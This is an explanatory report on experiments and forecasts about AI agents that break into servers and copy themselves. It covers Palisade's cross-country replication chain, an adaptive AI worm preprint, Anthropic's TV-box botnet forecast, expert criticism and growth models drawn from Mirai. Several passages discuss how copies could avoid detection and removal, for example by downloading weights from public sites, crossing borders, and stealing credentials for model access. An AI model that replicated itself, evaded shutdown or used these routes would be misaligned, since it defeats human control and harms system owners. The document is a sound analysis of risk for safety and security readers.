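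The other was the chain across four countries, which began when Qwen3.6-27B received its single prompt on a machine in Canada. A third copy was working in India 2 hours and 41 minutes later. The researchers had rented all four machines, each with a powerful enough processor, and had made each new target appear under the same name so that the original prompt would still work.

This run is good evidence that copies can keep going without help, but one run is too few to estimate how often they would. If the model had its usual 33% chance at each of the three break-ins, a complete chain would succeed about once in 27 launches. In a separate version of the test, in which the second agent started the next attack itself, Qwen3.5-122B made a working copy in 2 of 32 runs.

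### Weak targets and large files

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist who was not involved in the study, thinks it is probably the first demonstration of a model breaking into a server to copy itself onto it. But Landymore quotes him in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* describing the test environments as "like soft jelly in many cases". O'Reilly points out that the researchers had planted the weaknesses, and he expects the results to look much less frightening on a company network with even moderate monitoring. He also notes that malicious programs have been copying themselves for decades.

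A conventional computer worm is a small file, while an agent that takes its model along has to send something like 100 gigabytes across the network every time it breaks into another computer. O'Reilly's most specific objection is that this would almost certainly get the agent caught. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant whom Live Science interviewed, agrees, and adds that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly copy itself at present because it needs too much computing power.

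Palisade doesn't seem to have answered O'Reilly directly, but the paper deals with most of his points. Air and colleagues concede that the targets lacked the defences a real deployment would have, that real web applications rarely leave login details where an intruder can use them to take over the machine, and that the prompt named the target. They think the likely bottleneck outside the laboratory is finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped to run the model, and they did not test that step.

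They dispute the argument about size. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B are about 119 gigabytes, so O'Reilly's figure is fair, but companies that work with AI routinely move files this large. The copies also differed in how they moved and set up the model, so defenders would have no single pattern to look for. Each copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant.

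The point about AI companies is the strongest of these, because the machines powerful enough to run a model are often in places where large transfers are normal. O'Reilly is probably right about ordinary office networks, but few of the computers there could run the model. The comparison with Mandiant's 10-day median is weaker. The median covers real intrusions of every kind, including careful ones, and a program that sends 119 gigabytes to a new machine every hour should be easier to notice than most.

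Palisade ran no trials on a defended network, and O'Reilly's prediction rests on professional experience rather than measurement. A test on a network with ordinary monitoring, where the defenders don't know when to expect an attack, would do more to settle the disagreement than further runs against weak servers.

### Why the steps multiply

An attempt at replication succeeds only if every step succeeds. The chance of the whole is therefore the product of the chances of the steps, where each chance is taken among the attempts that got that far. For three steps A, B and C:

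P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

Opus 4 took control of the server in every run, but its overall success rate in the table is only 6% because it often failed at later steps. After breaking in, it found the model's files in 97% of runs, moved them in 23% of those, started the model in half of the runs that remained, and got an answer from it in half of those. Multiplying 0.97 × 0.23 × 0.50 × 0.50 gives 0.056, or about 6%.

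Multiplication also explains why success rates can rise suddenly. If a chain has four steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the whole chain succeeds 6% of the time. If the chance at each step rises to 90%, the chain succeeds 66% of the time. A model does not need a new kind of ability to make that jump, so a very low score on the whole chain is weak evidence that the next model will fail too.

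*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the preprint behind the research prototype that Clark described, reports the most elaborate test of a complete chain so far. A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, and computer owners can stop it by repairing the flaws it relies on. In this prototype, an open-weight model examines each machine and works out an attack for it. The model is small enough to run on a single high-end processor.

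The researchers built an isolated imitation of a company network with 33 virtual machines and released the worm into it 15 times, for seven days each time. They told the worm to spread, but didn't tell it what machines were there or what weaknesses they had, so it had more to find out than Palisade's agents did. The network was otherwise easy to attack. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, which the researchers acknowledge is artificial, and none ran security software that could detect or block an attack.

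Clark multiplied three success rates from the preprint. The worm identified a machine's weakness about 80% of the time, used it to gain full control about 53% of the time, and then launched a copy 88% of the time. The product is 0.80 × 0.53 × 0.88 = 0.37, so a little over a third of attempts would succeed at all three steps.

The overall success rate of 37% is Clark's own calculation, and it is approximate because the three rates Clark multiplied may not describe the same set of attempts. Guan and colleagues also give a success rate of 44% for break-ins "over all attempts". If that includes attempts in which the worm never found the weakness, the overall rate is 0.44 × 0.88, or 39%. If it covers only attempts in which the worm found one, the overall rate is 0.82 × 0.44 × 0.88, or 32%. Clark's figure falls between the two, and this uncertainty is much smaller than the uncertainty about how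 the worm would perform on a real network.

A failed attempt was not the end of the matter, since other copies could try the same machine again. On average the worm identified the weakness on 31.3 of the 33 machines, took full control of 23.1 and launched copies on 20.4. The same multiplication works here: 0.95 × 0.74 × 0.88 = 0.62, which is the share of the network that it reached. (The preprint gives the share it broke into as 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of 33 is 70%. The higher figure is the share of machines whose weakness the worm had identified.)

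Retrying helped less than the worm's average success rate would suggest. If every attempt had the same independent 37% chance, three attempts per machine would reach 75% of the network and five would reach 90%. After a week, the worm had reached only 62% on average, probably because some machines resisted repeated attempts while others were compromised quickly. The average success rate will therefore overstate how far a worm spreads if many of the machines it encounters are hard to compromise.

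The 88% for launching copies reflects the combined work of the model and tools that the researchers wrote for it. On its own, the model kept making errors when it tried to install the worm on a new machine. The researchers' tools therefore handled most of the installation, and the model stepped in when a tool failed. This design is legitimate because a criminal could write such tools too, but the agents in Palisade's experiment had to work out the installation with general-purpose software.

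In the main runs, the copies also relied on a model service that Guan and colleagues provided, because there weren't enough processors to give each copy its own. In a separate test, the worm installed its own model on a suitable machine in 22 of 32 attempts, or 69%. That figure includes launching the copy, so it replaces the 88% in Clark's product and lowers the result to about 29%. Only 5 of the 33 machines were meant to be able to run a model. On the other 28, a copy would have to send its requests to a model on another infected machine. Such copies resemble a harness-only replicator, except that no company could cut off their access to the model.

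The researchers were unusually careful about counting successes. Because the worm sometimes rewrote its own code, they did not rely on its logs alone. A separate program checked whether a copy was really running on the machines, and they counted a success only if it appeared in both records. The preprint had not completed peer review when it appeared, and the researchers withheld many details to avoid helping anyone rebuild the worm, so outsiders can check the arithmetic but cannot yet verify the experiment.

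A reader can also use the seven questions to find which probabilities are missing from the multiplication. When researchers supply a step, they set its chance of success to 1. Palisade did this for finding a suitable server and for going unnoticed. If, purely for illustration, an agent managed each of those half the time, the success rate would drop from 81% to 20% for Opus 4.6 and from 33% to 8% for Qwen3.6-27B. Nobody knows the real values, which would differ between a neglected server and a bank.

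### What the researchers supplied and what the agents did

| Study | What the researchers supplied | What the agents did | Did copies make further copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepliBench, 2025 (Black and colleagues) | Instructions for separate tasks, mostly with simulated services | Completed many single steps but failed identity checks and struggled with lasting installations | One task required it, in a group of tasks where models struggled |
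| Fudan University, 2024 and 2025 (Pan and colleagues for the second study) | The order to replicate, a login, a machine on the same server and start-up scripts | Copied their own weights and harness, added missing software and started the copy | Not part of the main test, in which the copy only had to answer a greeting |
| Palisade Research, 2026 (Air and colleagues) | The order to break in and replicate, a named server with a planted weakness, enough computing power and no defences | Found the weakness, took control and installed a model: Qwen installed itself, while Claude and GPT installed Qwen | Yes, Qwen did so over three machines in a row |
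| AI worm, 2026 (Guan and colleagues) | The order to spread, installation tools, a shared model service and a network with a weakness on every machine and no defences | Found the machines and their weaknesses, devised the attacks and launched copies | Yes, for up to seven generations |

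## Checking a forecast against the experiment behind it

Palisade's study and the AI worm study reported what agents did under stated conditions. A forecast adds a claim about conditions nobody has tested yet. A reader can judge it by splitting it into clauses and looking for the result that supports each one. The forecast that Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published on 12 October 2026 is good practice, because they ran several experiments and some of their most alarming clauses have no experiment supporting them.

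### What Zhou and Freeman predicted

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within a year AI might hijack "the entire internet" with "a persistent botnet". A botnet is a large group of devices that an attacker has hijacked. Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* reports that sceptics thought AI models were too big to move efficiently and would not find enough computing power. Zhou and Freeman described how a replicator could get round both problems by using a small open-weight model and pooling the processors of cheap, badly protected devices such as TV boxes and smart ovens.

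The forecast they put a date on is much narrower than Amodei's. Their post, quoted in Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*, predicts that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will "match this capability level by the end of this year". They mean the level of GLM-5.2, the only open-weight model that completed their test of the whole copying cycle.

The Straits Times wrongly merged this claim with the undated one about actual replicators, reporting that small models "would be able to autonomously replicate" by the end of 2026. Global News described the small models and then reported that "the models" had replicated across a test network, but none of the small ones did so unaided. GLM-5.2 did, but it has 744 billion parameters, about 25 times the limit for a small model.

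### What each experiment found

The Czech article *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* (volny.centrum.cz) lists Zhou and Freeman's five steps of replication. The agent finds a target, gains the right to run programs on it, sends over the weights and harness, gets the model running, and repeats the process from there. Three of the experiments covered only the fourth step, getting a model running.

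The TV boxes in the headlines come from an experiment described in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. Researchers ran a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole model, so each ran a piece of it. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second, where a token is a short piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. This is a result about hardware, because the researchers themselves split the model across the boxes and no agent had to break in or organize anything.

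Another experiment tested whether a small model could set itself up on different kinds of machine. Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, got a model running on 8 of 9 hardware types. This is the best evidence for Zhou and Freeman's claim that an AI worm could "figure out unfamiliar devices on its own". But the figure counts hardware types, so the model could have failed in many of its attempts. The machines Tom's Hardware lists also include Macs, servers and data-centre processors, all far more powerful than a TV box, so success on them is little evidence that a model could do the same on a smart oven.

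In the experiment with inherited notes, copies of Qwen3.5-9B attempted a set-up task and left notes for later copies. The first generation succeeded 45% of the time. Digital Trends reports 84% by the fifth generation, while volny.centrum.cz gives a range of 61% to 84% for the later generations, so 84% is the best result, not the typical one. The improvement came from better instructions, without retraining. This improvement matters because a replicator that fails at more than half of its installations wastes most of its break-ins. But notes probably help most when the next device resembles the last, and household devices vary a lot.

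Only the network experiment went through the whole cycle. The researchers rented eight machines in Google's cloud, made each imitate an Android device, and put an agent on one of them with instructions to spread to the others. When the agent ran on GLM-5.2, it reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. With only five trials, the true rate of complete coverage could be anywhere from 28% to 99%, but an agent that reached at least seven devices every time is clearly competent at this task. Smaller models completed individual steps but could not combine them to carry out the whole task. The researchers had given them a way to ask a larger model for help, but they did not use it effectively.

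The test was easy because the devices let the agent in without a password, which is why Zhou and Freeman call the result an "upper bound on real-world success". Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), which quotes that phrase, is partisan but accurate on this point. The test was also unrealistic because GLM-5.2, whose weights would fill over 250 times the memory of one TV box, worked from its separate server throughout. It installed Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on each device.

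Those Llama copies almost certainly could not have continued the process, since stronger small models failed at it. GLM-5.2 still directed the process from its server, so switching off that server would have ended the outbreak. The central problem, as Tom's Hardware rightly notes, is that the models able to complete the cycle are so far too large for the target devices.

### What 0.39 tokens a second means

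At 0.39 tokens a second, each token takes about 2.6 seconds. The boxes write some 18 words a minute, which is slower than most people type, and need about two minutes for a command of 50 tokens. An agent also has to write out its reasoning and try again when a command fails, so the text adds up quickly. The time needed for 10,000 tokens, or about 7,500 words, is

10,000 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 25,600 seconds ≈ 7.1 hours.

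Setting up a model on a new device takes much longer than that. Zhou and Freeman counted the tokens used in their set-up experiments and calculated how long TV boxes would need to produce them. They estimated 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours, or about three to six days, for the Gemma model. If writing tokens took up all of that time, the Gemma figures would correspond to roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens. The estimates exclude the time needed to find a device and send the weights. No TV box has actually set up a model on another one.

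The measured speed is also higher than boxes in different homes would reach, because the 15 test boxes shared a local network, while boxes in different homes would have to exchange intermediate results over the internet for every token. The test boxes also had 4 gigabytes of memory, which Tom's Hardware calls a relative luxury in boxes this cheap.

Zhou and Freeman also estimated how much computing power a very large botnet would supply. They used the size of Kimwolf, which had infected more than two million devices at its peak. If every 15 devices ran one copy of the Gemma model, a botnet of that size would run about 133,000 copies. Their combined output would equal that of roughly 40 H100s, an earlier generation of Nvidia data-centre processor, or one H100 for about every 50,000 hijacked devices.

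Tom's Hardware is right that this is an unimpressive way to run AI, but a botnet can do a lot of damage with very little computing power. Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* describes Mirai, a botnet of routers and cameras that contained no AI. In 2016 its operators overloaded a company that much of the internet relied on, taking Amazon, Reddit and Twitter offline for many users. A slow model could be dangerous if it only had to keep such a botnet growing.

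### From the experiments to the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman estimated the date in the forecast by measuring how fast small open-weight models' scores had risen on the Epoch Capabilities Index and extending that trend to GLM-5.2's score. The index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests of general ability into one score.

The forecast of a replicator has one stated condition, that the improvement continues at its historical rate. It also depends on a small model with GLM-5.2's score being as good at replication as GLM-5.2 is. Pan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between general test scores and self-copying, which gives this some support. But that correlation accounts for only about half of the variation (0.69² = 0.48), so two models with the same score could differ widely at replication. A small model might do well on short test questions and still lose track of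 an installation that lasts for days.

The necessary level could also be lower than GLM-5.2's. No other open-weight model completed the cycle, so the threshold could lie anywhere between GLM-5.2's score and that of the best model that failed. If it is lower, small models might reach it sooner than forecast. Five months before the post, Air and colleagues had already seen a 27-billion-parameter model, small by Anthropic's definition, copy itself on data-centre processors. But nobody had shown a small model doing so on hardware as weak as a TV box.

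Zhou and Freeman were more careful about these limits than much of the coverage was. They expect "a future awash with agents running on all types of hardware", but call this "a prediction that goes beyond our experiments". Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* also quotes them as saying it is "uncertain exactly what form autonomous AI replication will take". The possibilities they mention include a slow spread through household devices and a powerful model breaking into data centres. Their experiments did not demonstrate replication through data centres, as The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports.

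Freeman was less guarded on X. According to Freedom Bunker, he admitted that the work sounded "kind of sci-fi" and concluded, "whatever we do, they're coming!" The experiments don't support anything like that certainty.

### Matching each clause to a result

| Claim | Result behind it | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Small models can do many of the steps | Qwen3.5-9B got a model running on 8 of 9 hardware types | Joining the steps together, and breaking into protected devices |
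| Cheap devices can run a capable model | Gemma ran across 15 TV boxes at 0.39 tokens a second | The same across separate homes, on devices that an agent has hijacked |
| Copies can improve on earlier copies | Notes raised success from 45% to between 61% and 84% | Whether notes help on a very different device |
| Some models can complete the whole cycle | GLM-5.2 reached all 8 emulated devices in 4 of 5 trials | The cycle with passwords in place, run by a model on the devices themselves |
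| Small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 | A trend in general test scores | Whether equal scores mean equal ability to replicate |
| Small replicators may be possible soon after | None | All of the above in one system |
| Nobody could shut a replicator down at a central point | None, since the test network depended on one server | Whether a network with no such server would keep working |

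The rows with results describe different models on different machines. Qwen3.5-9B adapted to new hardware, Gemma ran on the TV boxes, and GLM-5.2 did the copying. The kind of replicator in the forecast would need all three abilities in one small model. Nobody has built one, though a reader who adds up the results will easily imagine it.

The same check applies to the claim in the post's title that models "may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter". The network experiment ran on rented cloud machines, and GLM-5.2 ran on another server. The TV boxes needed no data centre, but nothing replicated on them. The word "may" makes the title defensible as a prediction, but many readers will have taken it for a finding.

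### Testing the objections

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ, made the most detailed criticism that Nolan quotes. He pointed out that the researchers' own testing software launched the agents, that the researchers had told them to spread, and that access to the targets was "deliberately left unauthenticated". In his view, the experiment "was engineered to succeed, and even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline".

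The complaint about orders is irrelevant, because the forecast is about capability and a criminal could give the same order. The complaint about the testing software is stronger, because if that software also started the agent on each new device, the researchers supplied part of the cycle, much as Guan and colleagues supplied installation tools for their worm.

Kurtzer is right that using open devices removed a step that could stop a real attack, but those devices were less artificial than he implies. Volny.centrum.cz reports that Synthient researchers studying Kimwolf in early 2026 found that some cheap boxes leave the factory without proper login protection. Open access is realistic for those boxes, but not for most phones and computers. His last point is his strongest, since the network experiment did not show a small model replicating without a data centre.

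Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Global News that running a small model on cheap TVs "does not a security crisis make". He called the post an interesting technical paper with a hint, or more, of "vendor exaggeration". That is a fair judgement of the TV boxes, but it leaves out the network experiment, which is better evidence of danger because an agent did the spreading. The charge of exaggeration fits Amodei's warning about "the entire internet" much better than it fits the forecast that gives a date. Nothing in these experiments suggests a botnet on that scale within a year.

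Michael Bailey, a professor at Georgia Tech, has studied internet worms since the early 2000s and co-wrote a study of Mirai that Zhou and Freeman cite. He told Engadget that adaptability isn't new, because Mirai already ran on many kinds of device. Having AI do the adaptation that used to require a person for each kind of processor would be new, but Bailey doesn't think the experiments demonstrated this "in a compelling way". That seems slightly harsh, because getting a model running on 8 of 9 hardware types tests that work directly, if on a small scale. But the test covered only installation, and an attacker would also need the AI to find a way into each kind of device.

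Bailey also calls the term "self-replicating" something of a misnomer, because splitting a model across many devices doesn't put a full copy on each. He expects a real AI botnet to install a small coordinating program on most devices and send it instructions from elsewhere. Under this report's definition, 15 boxes that together run a separate working copy would count as one replica, so splitting the model doesn't rule out self-replication. His objection does apply to the network experiment, where the model doing the copying installed a different model.

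He also claims that an AI botnet could change its own behaviour only by retraining its models. That is probably too strong, because the worm that Guan and colleagues built sometimes rewrote its own code while its model stayed the same, and inherited notes changed how well later copies of Qwen performed.

The old objection about size still partly holds. The TV boxes show that weak devices can supply enough computing power to run a model, but only very slowly. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that sending the model to them is still conspicuous. According to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*, they expect defenders to be able to notice several gigabytes arriving at a newly infected device, so a replicator would have to trade speed against stealth. Not every device would need to hold a model, which would reduce the traffic, but devices that share a split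 model must also keep exchanging data. Tom's Hardware expects all this to make the activity very easy to detect. That is plausible on a company network, but less so in a home where nobody checks the TV box's traffic.

### The experts who took it seriously

Several independent experts found the forecast credible, though mostly in a weaker form than the headlines suggested. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, told Global News he was worried that an AI worm could improvise ways to hijack devices. Anthropic's network experiment is poor evidence for that worry, because the devices were open and the agent didn't need to improvise a way in. The worm that Guan and colleagues tested is better evidence, because it had to work out an attack for each machine.

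Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought it made sense to consider the possibility after a summer of incidents with AI agents. She said of its likelihood, "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed", and Global News reports that she regards the post as more of a hypothetical than a prediction. That description fits the clause about replicators well, but the clause about matching GLM-5.2 is a prediction because it sets a date by which it can be proved wrong.

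Chris Canal runs EquiStamp, a company that evaluates models for AI laboratories and governments, so he is not a complete outsider. He told Engadget that Anthropic's date was "maybe a little earlier" than his own, and that he would have started to worry seriously around the summer of 2027. The two estimates are about six months apart, which is a small gap for a question this uncertain. Canal added that Anthropic's staff may know things about current research that he doesn't. Bailey, despite his objections, also told Engadget that he expects self-replicating models to appear, though he doubts they will take the form Anthropic describes.

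### What would count as the forecast coming true

At the end of October 2026, both of Engadget's experts still described self-replicating small models as a future development. The part of the forecast with a deadline will be correct if an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters or fewer matches GLM-5.2 on the Epoch index by 31 December. That score would not show whether the model can replicate itself, which would have to be tested by rerunning the network experiment. If a small model reached the score but failed the rerun, the trend would have held, but general test scores would be a poor guide to replication.

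Passing the rerun would not settle the forecast's claim about replicators if the model ran on a separate server and the devices had no passwords. Settling it would require a small model to run on the devices it had taken over, however slowly, and start the next working copy from there.

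## Estimating whether copies would spread and survive

A population of copies lasts only if each copy makes, on average, at least one more before somebody deletes it, its machine breaks down or the money for its server runs out. Even a small model that could start its next copy from a hijacked TV box would be no great danger if the chain died out a week later.

METR named this danger in its 2024 post *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. Air and colleagues summarize the threat as autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. Experiments so far have mostly been about acquiring resources. In Palisade's chain of copies across four countries, nobody tried to remove the copies, and the researchers ended the run while the third copy could still attack.

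### A growth equation

Suppose each copy tries *a* machines a day. A share *v* of those machines are both open to attack and able to run the model, and the copy succeeds on a share *s* of these. A share *d* of all copies disappears every day. The population then changes each day by the fraction

*a* × *v* × *s* − *d*

and it grows only if *a* × *v* × *s* is larger than *d*.

The success rates in the table are those Palisade measured for Qwen3.6-27B (33%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (81%). All the other figures are invented, including the 100 machines each copy tries per day and the 5% of copies that disappear daily.

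| Success rate *s* | Suitable share *v* | New copies per copy per day | Share lost per day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.001 | 0.033 | 0.05 | Halves in about 41 days |
| 0.81 | 0.001 | 0.081 | 0.05 | Doubles in about 22 days |
| 0.81 | 0.0005 | 0.0405 | 0.05 | Halves in about 73 days |

Raising the success rate from 33% to 81% turns a shrinking population into a growing one, and halving the share of suitable machines makes it shrink again. So a success rate alone, however high, can't show whether copies would spread. At a success rate of 81%, the population breaks even when one machine in 1,620 is suitable. Palisade did not test how an agent would find suitable machines, so its experiment gives no estimate of *v*.

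Chance also matters when there are few copies. In the second row, a copy lasts 20 days on average and makes 1.62 new ones in that time, but many copies disappear before they make any. If every copy has the same constant chances of copying itself and of disappearing, a line that starts from a single copy dies out with probability *d* ÷ (*a* × *v* × *s*), which is 62% here. Launching ten copies at once would cut the risk of all their lines dying out to under 1%.

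A person can also keep a failing population going by launching new copies. The population in the first row loses 1.7% a day, but if a criminal launched one new copy every day, the population would settle at about 59 copies. An outsider who saw that steady number might wrongly conclude that the copies were sustaining themselves.

### Palisade's simulator and Anthropic's estimate

Palisade built a public simulator to show how its results might scale up. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the simulator uses the success rates and copying times from the experiment and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. In the simulation, Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, which means the number doubled about every 53 minutes.

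A simple calculation gives that speed. If every copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes and 81% of attempts succeed, the population grows by a factor of 1.81 each time and doubles about every 53 minutes. Air and colleagues measured 30 to 60 minutes per copy, so 45 minutes is a reasonable figure. But the calculation assumes that every machine a copy tries is suitable (*v* = 1) and that no copy ever disappears (*d* = 0).

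At the same pace there would be 169 million copies after a day and over 250 for every person on Earth after a day and a half, but the supply of targets would run out long before that. If only one machine in 1,000 were suitable and each attempt still took 45 minutes, the doubling time would rise from 53 minutes to about 27 days, even if no copies were removed. This overstates the doubling time, since an agent could dismiss most unsuitable machines in seconds, but it shows how much the result depends on assuming unlimited targets.

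The simulation also assumes that the copies are as capable as Opus. In the experiment, Opus installed Qwen, which copied itself far less reliably, so a real outbreak started this way would slow down after the first generation.

Zhou and Freeman expect far slower growth on household devices. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* quotes their estimate of "a doubling time of days". Their measurements lead to a similar figure. Each set-up on a TV box took 28 to 51 hours, and Qwen3.5-9B had a 45% success rate without inherited notes. At those rates, the population would double every two to four days. At the best success rate with notes, 84%, it would double in roughly one and a half to two and a half days.

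Those doubling times don't account for removals or the search for new devices. They would also be longer for the Gemma model, because each of its copies needs 15 boxes and several days to set up. The Korea Times writes in its account of Anthropic's post that the network keeps growing if the hijacked devices infect enough others. The equation expresses the same necessary condition, but Anthropic's experiments did not test whether real devices would meet it.

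Tom's Hardware objects that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 "agent-years" even at 28 hours per device. That total is correct, but the copies would be working at the same time. Growing from one device to two million takes 21 doublings, or about 24 days at 28 hours each, if every attempt succeeds and nobody cleans a device. Failures, removals and a shortage of targets are much better reasons to doubt growth on that scale.

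### What happened with Mirai

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, is an unusually good record of how Mirai, the 2016 botnet of routers and cameras, grew and declined. The researchers monitored traffic to 4.7 million internet addresses for seven months and recognized Mirai's scans by a quirk in them. They saw scans from 55.4 million addresses, but home devices often change addresses, so they counted the devices scanning at the start of each hour. By that count, Mirai never held more than about 600,000 devices at once. A headline figure based on addresses could therefore exaggerate an outbreak's size many times over.

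Mirai infected 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes, and researchers estimated its early doubling time at about 75 minutes. Two older worms, Code Red and Blaster, doubled every 37 and 9 minutes, both faster than the 53 minutes in Palisade's simulation. But a doubling time from the first hours of an outbreak is a poor guide even to the rest of the day. If Mirai had kept doubling every 75 minutes, its first 11,000 devices would have become more than 600 million by the twentieth hour, but the actual number was 64,500.

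In September 2016 Mirai levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices. The equation can explain a plateau, because *v* falls as copies occupy the suitable machines. In the second row of the table, growth would stop once copies held about 38% of the suitable machines, since new infections would then only replace lost copies. Restarting a device removed Mirai but left it vulnerable, so Mirai could infect it again.

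Repairing a device, by contrast, removes it as a target. In late November 2016 a variant of Mirai used a new way into home routers, and the number of infected devices jumped to 600,000. Deutsche Telekom repaired its routers soon afterwards, and the number fell. By the end of February 2017 it was about 100,000. The three networks with the largest declines had lost between 80% and 98.5% of their infections, and Antonakakis and colleagues take this as a sign that the operators had acted. Ten networks had held 44% of all infections, so a few companies could remove a large share of them.

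Anthropic's post gives figures for one such measure, in which internet providers quarantine infected homes. According to NDTV, quarantine cleared 92% of Mirai infections in 14 days, compared with 74% when providers did not notify customers. At a steady daily rate, those figures correspond to losses of about 17% and 9% a day, either of which would make the growing population in the table shrink. The rates apply only where a provider acts, though, and software that survived a restart would be harder to clear.

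Mirai also shows that the invented figures are not typical of household devices. At its peak, its infected devices occupied about one in every 6,600 of the addresses it could scan, a much smaller share than one in 1,000. A simple program can succeed with a very small *v* because its *a* is very large. The researchers counted a device as scanning only if it sent at least five probes a second, which is 432,000 a day if it never paused.

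AI's biggest effect could be on how quickly *v* recovers after repairs. Mirai's growth in November depended on people adding a new way to break into devices. A worm like the one Guan and colleagues tested, which works out an attack for each machine, might find new ways in by itself. Michael Bailey, who studied Mirai, told Engadget that AI will "change the economics between attackers and defenders" in this way, without doing anything fundamentally new. But he expects agents to struggle against well-protected devices.

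### What limits the growth of AI copies

For a weight-based replicator, *v* depends mainly on memory. Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-122B on two H100 processors and the two smaller Qwen models on one A100, an older type. They say only a small share of servers reachable from the internet have suitable processors. Epoch AI expects the best home graphics cards to handle models at least as large as the two smaller ones, so gaming computers could eventually host copies too.

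Household devices are far more plentiful, but a model that can run on them is likely to be small or slow, which makes it less likely to succeed and means each copy takes longer. TechRadar mentions that some newer security cameras and video-conferencing systems contain chips designed to run small AI models, which could get around this problem. A replicator that could use those chips would have weak targets and run at a tolerable speed, though Anthropic's hardware tests, as reported, don't include such a camera.

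A slow model doesn't necessarily slow the search for targets, because an ordinary program can do the scanning. More than half of the devices infected by Mirai scanned at under 250 bytes a second, so even very weak hardware can do this work. Tom's Hardware describes a hybrid that uses conventional code for routine work and AI only when something unexpected happens. The model's speed would limit how fast such a replicator solves new problems, but most of the copying could run as fast as ordinary malware.

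More scanning also attracts more attention, so *a* and *d* tend to rise together. In the first row of the table, trying 200 machines a day instead of 100 would produce 0.066 new copies per copy per day, enough for growth if daily losses stayed at 5%. Growth would stop if the extra scanning raised daily losses to 6.6%.

The large transfers that critics expect to expose a self-copying agent don't have to come from the machine that made the attack. In some of Palisade's successful runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent chose on its own to download the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for AI models. A download from a well-known site probably looks less suspicious than a huge transfer between two unrelated machines, but it also gives the company that runs the site a chance to notice or block the requests.

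How quickly defenders detect copies matters as much as whether they detect them. If defenders removed every copy as soon as they found it, the 10-day median detection time that Air and colleagues cite from Mandiant would mean losses of nearly 7% a day. The population in the second row would still grow, but barely. Removal can take longer when copies are in several countries. The Decoder reports that Palisade's agent crossed borders as easily as it moved between machines in one region, while the people trying to shut it down would have to deal with a different legal system in each country.

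### Paying for computing power

An agent that can't break into suitable machines could rent them. Air and colleagues give a price of $1 to $2 an hour for one A100, so each copy of a smaller Qwen model would have to earn $24 to $48 a day to stay online, and twice that to pay for a second copy. A copy of Qwen3.5-122B would cost $120 to $192 a day. The Moltbook agent that Scott Alexander described seems to have earned only about a dollar in total.

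TechRadar reports that Anthropic suggested a replicator could raise money by selling its computing power through a freelancing service. Hijacked TV boxes would earn very little this way. Zhou and Freeman equate two million hijacked devices with about 40 H100s. At Air and colleagues' prices, renting that many H100s costs $2,400 to $3,840 a day, or less than a fifth of a cent per device.

A population of TV boxes would probably have to steal its computing power. A population on rented servers has a harder time hiding from those who can remove it, because the server company can investigate its account and end the service. Theft, fraud or a human backer could pay for the servers, but the replicator would then depend on the crime continuing or the backer being willing to keep paying.

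### Copying the model or only the harness

A harness-only replicator avoids many of these limits. It can run on almost any computer that runs ordinary software, and it can use a stronger model than any hijacked TV box could hold. But access to that model costs money. TechRadar describes Anthropic's concern that such a replicator could steal people's login credentials for commercial AI services, so that they would be charged for its use.

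| | Weight-based replicator | Harness-only replicator |
|---|---|---|
| What moves to the new machine | The model's weights, often many gigabytes, and the harness | The harness, instructions and memory files |
| Which machines can host it | Those with enough memory, or groups that share the model | Most computers with an internet connection |
| What it has to pay for or steal | Computing power | Access to a company's model |
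| Who can stop it | Owners and network operators, machine by machine | The model's provider, for many copies at once |

The harness-only replicator has a larger *v* in the equation and probably a higher *s*. It also faces a risk that a steady daily loss doesn't capture. If every copy relies on the same provider, that provider can end the whole population in a day, no matter how well the copies had been spreading. If the population in the second row of the table were instead divided equally among three providers and one cut off its share, the remaining copies would need about 13 days to make up the loss, provided that the other two providers did nothing.

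A provider first has to recognize the copies. Requests from an agent that keeps opening servers and copying files may look much like those from a legitimate business, particularly if they come through many stolen accounts. But the provider sees every request, whereas nobody can monitor a weight-based replicator this way. Harness-only replicators are therefore probably easier both to start and to stop.

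The two kinds could also merge. A harness-only replicator that lost access to one company's model could switch to another company's, or to an open-weight model on a hijacked server. With the open-weight model it could continue without any provider, but it would need suitable hardware and would probably have a weaker model. Cutting off access therefore offers less protection as open-weight models get better at long tasks.

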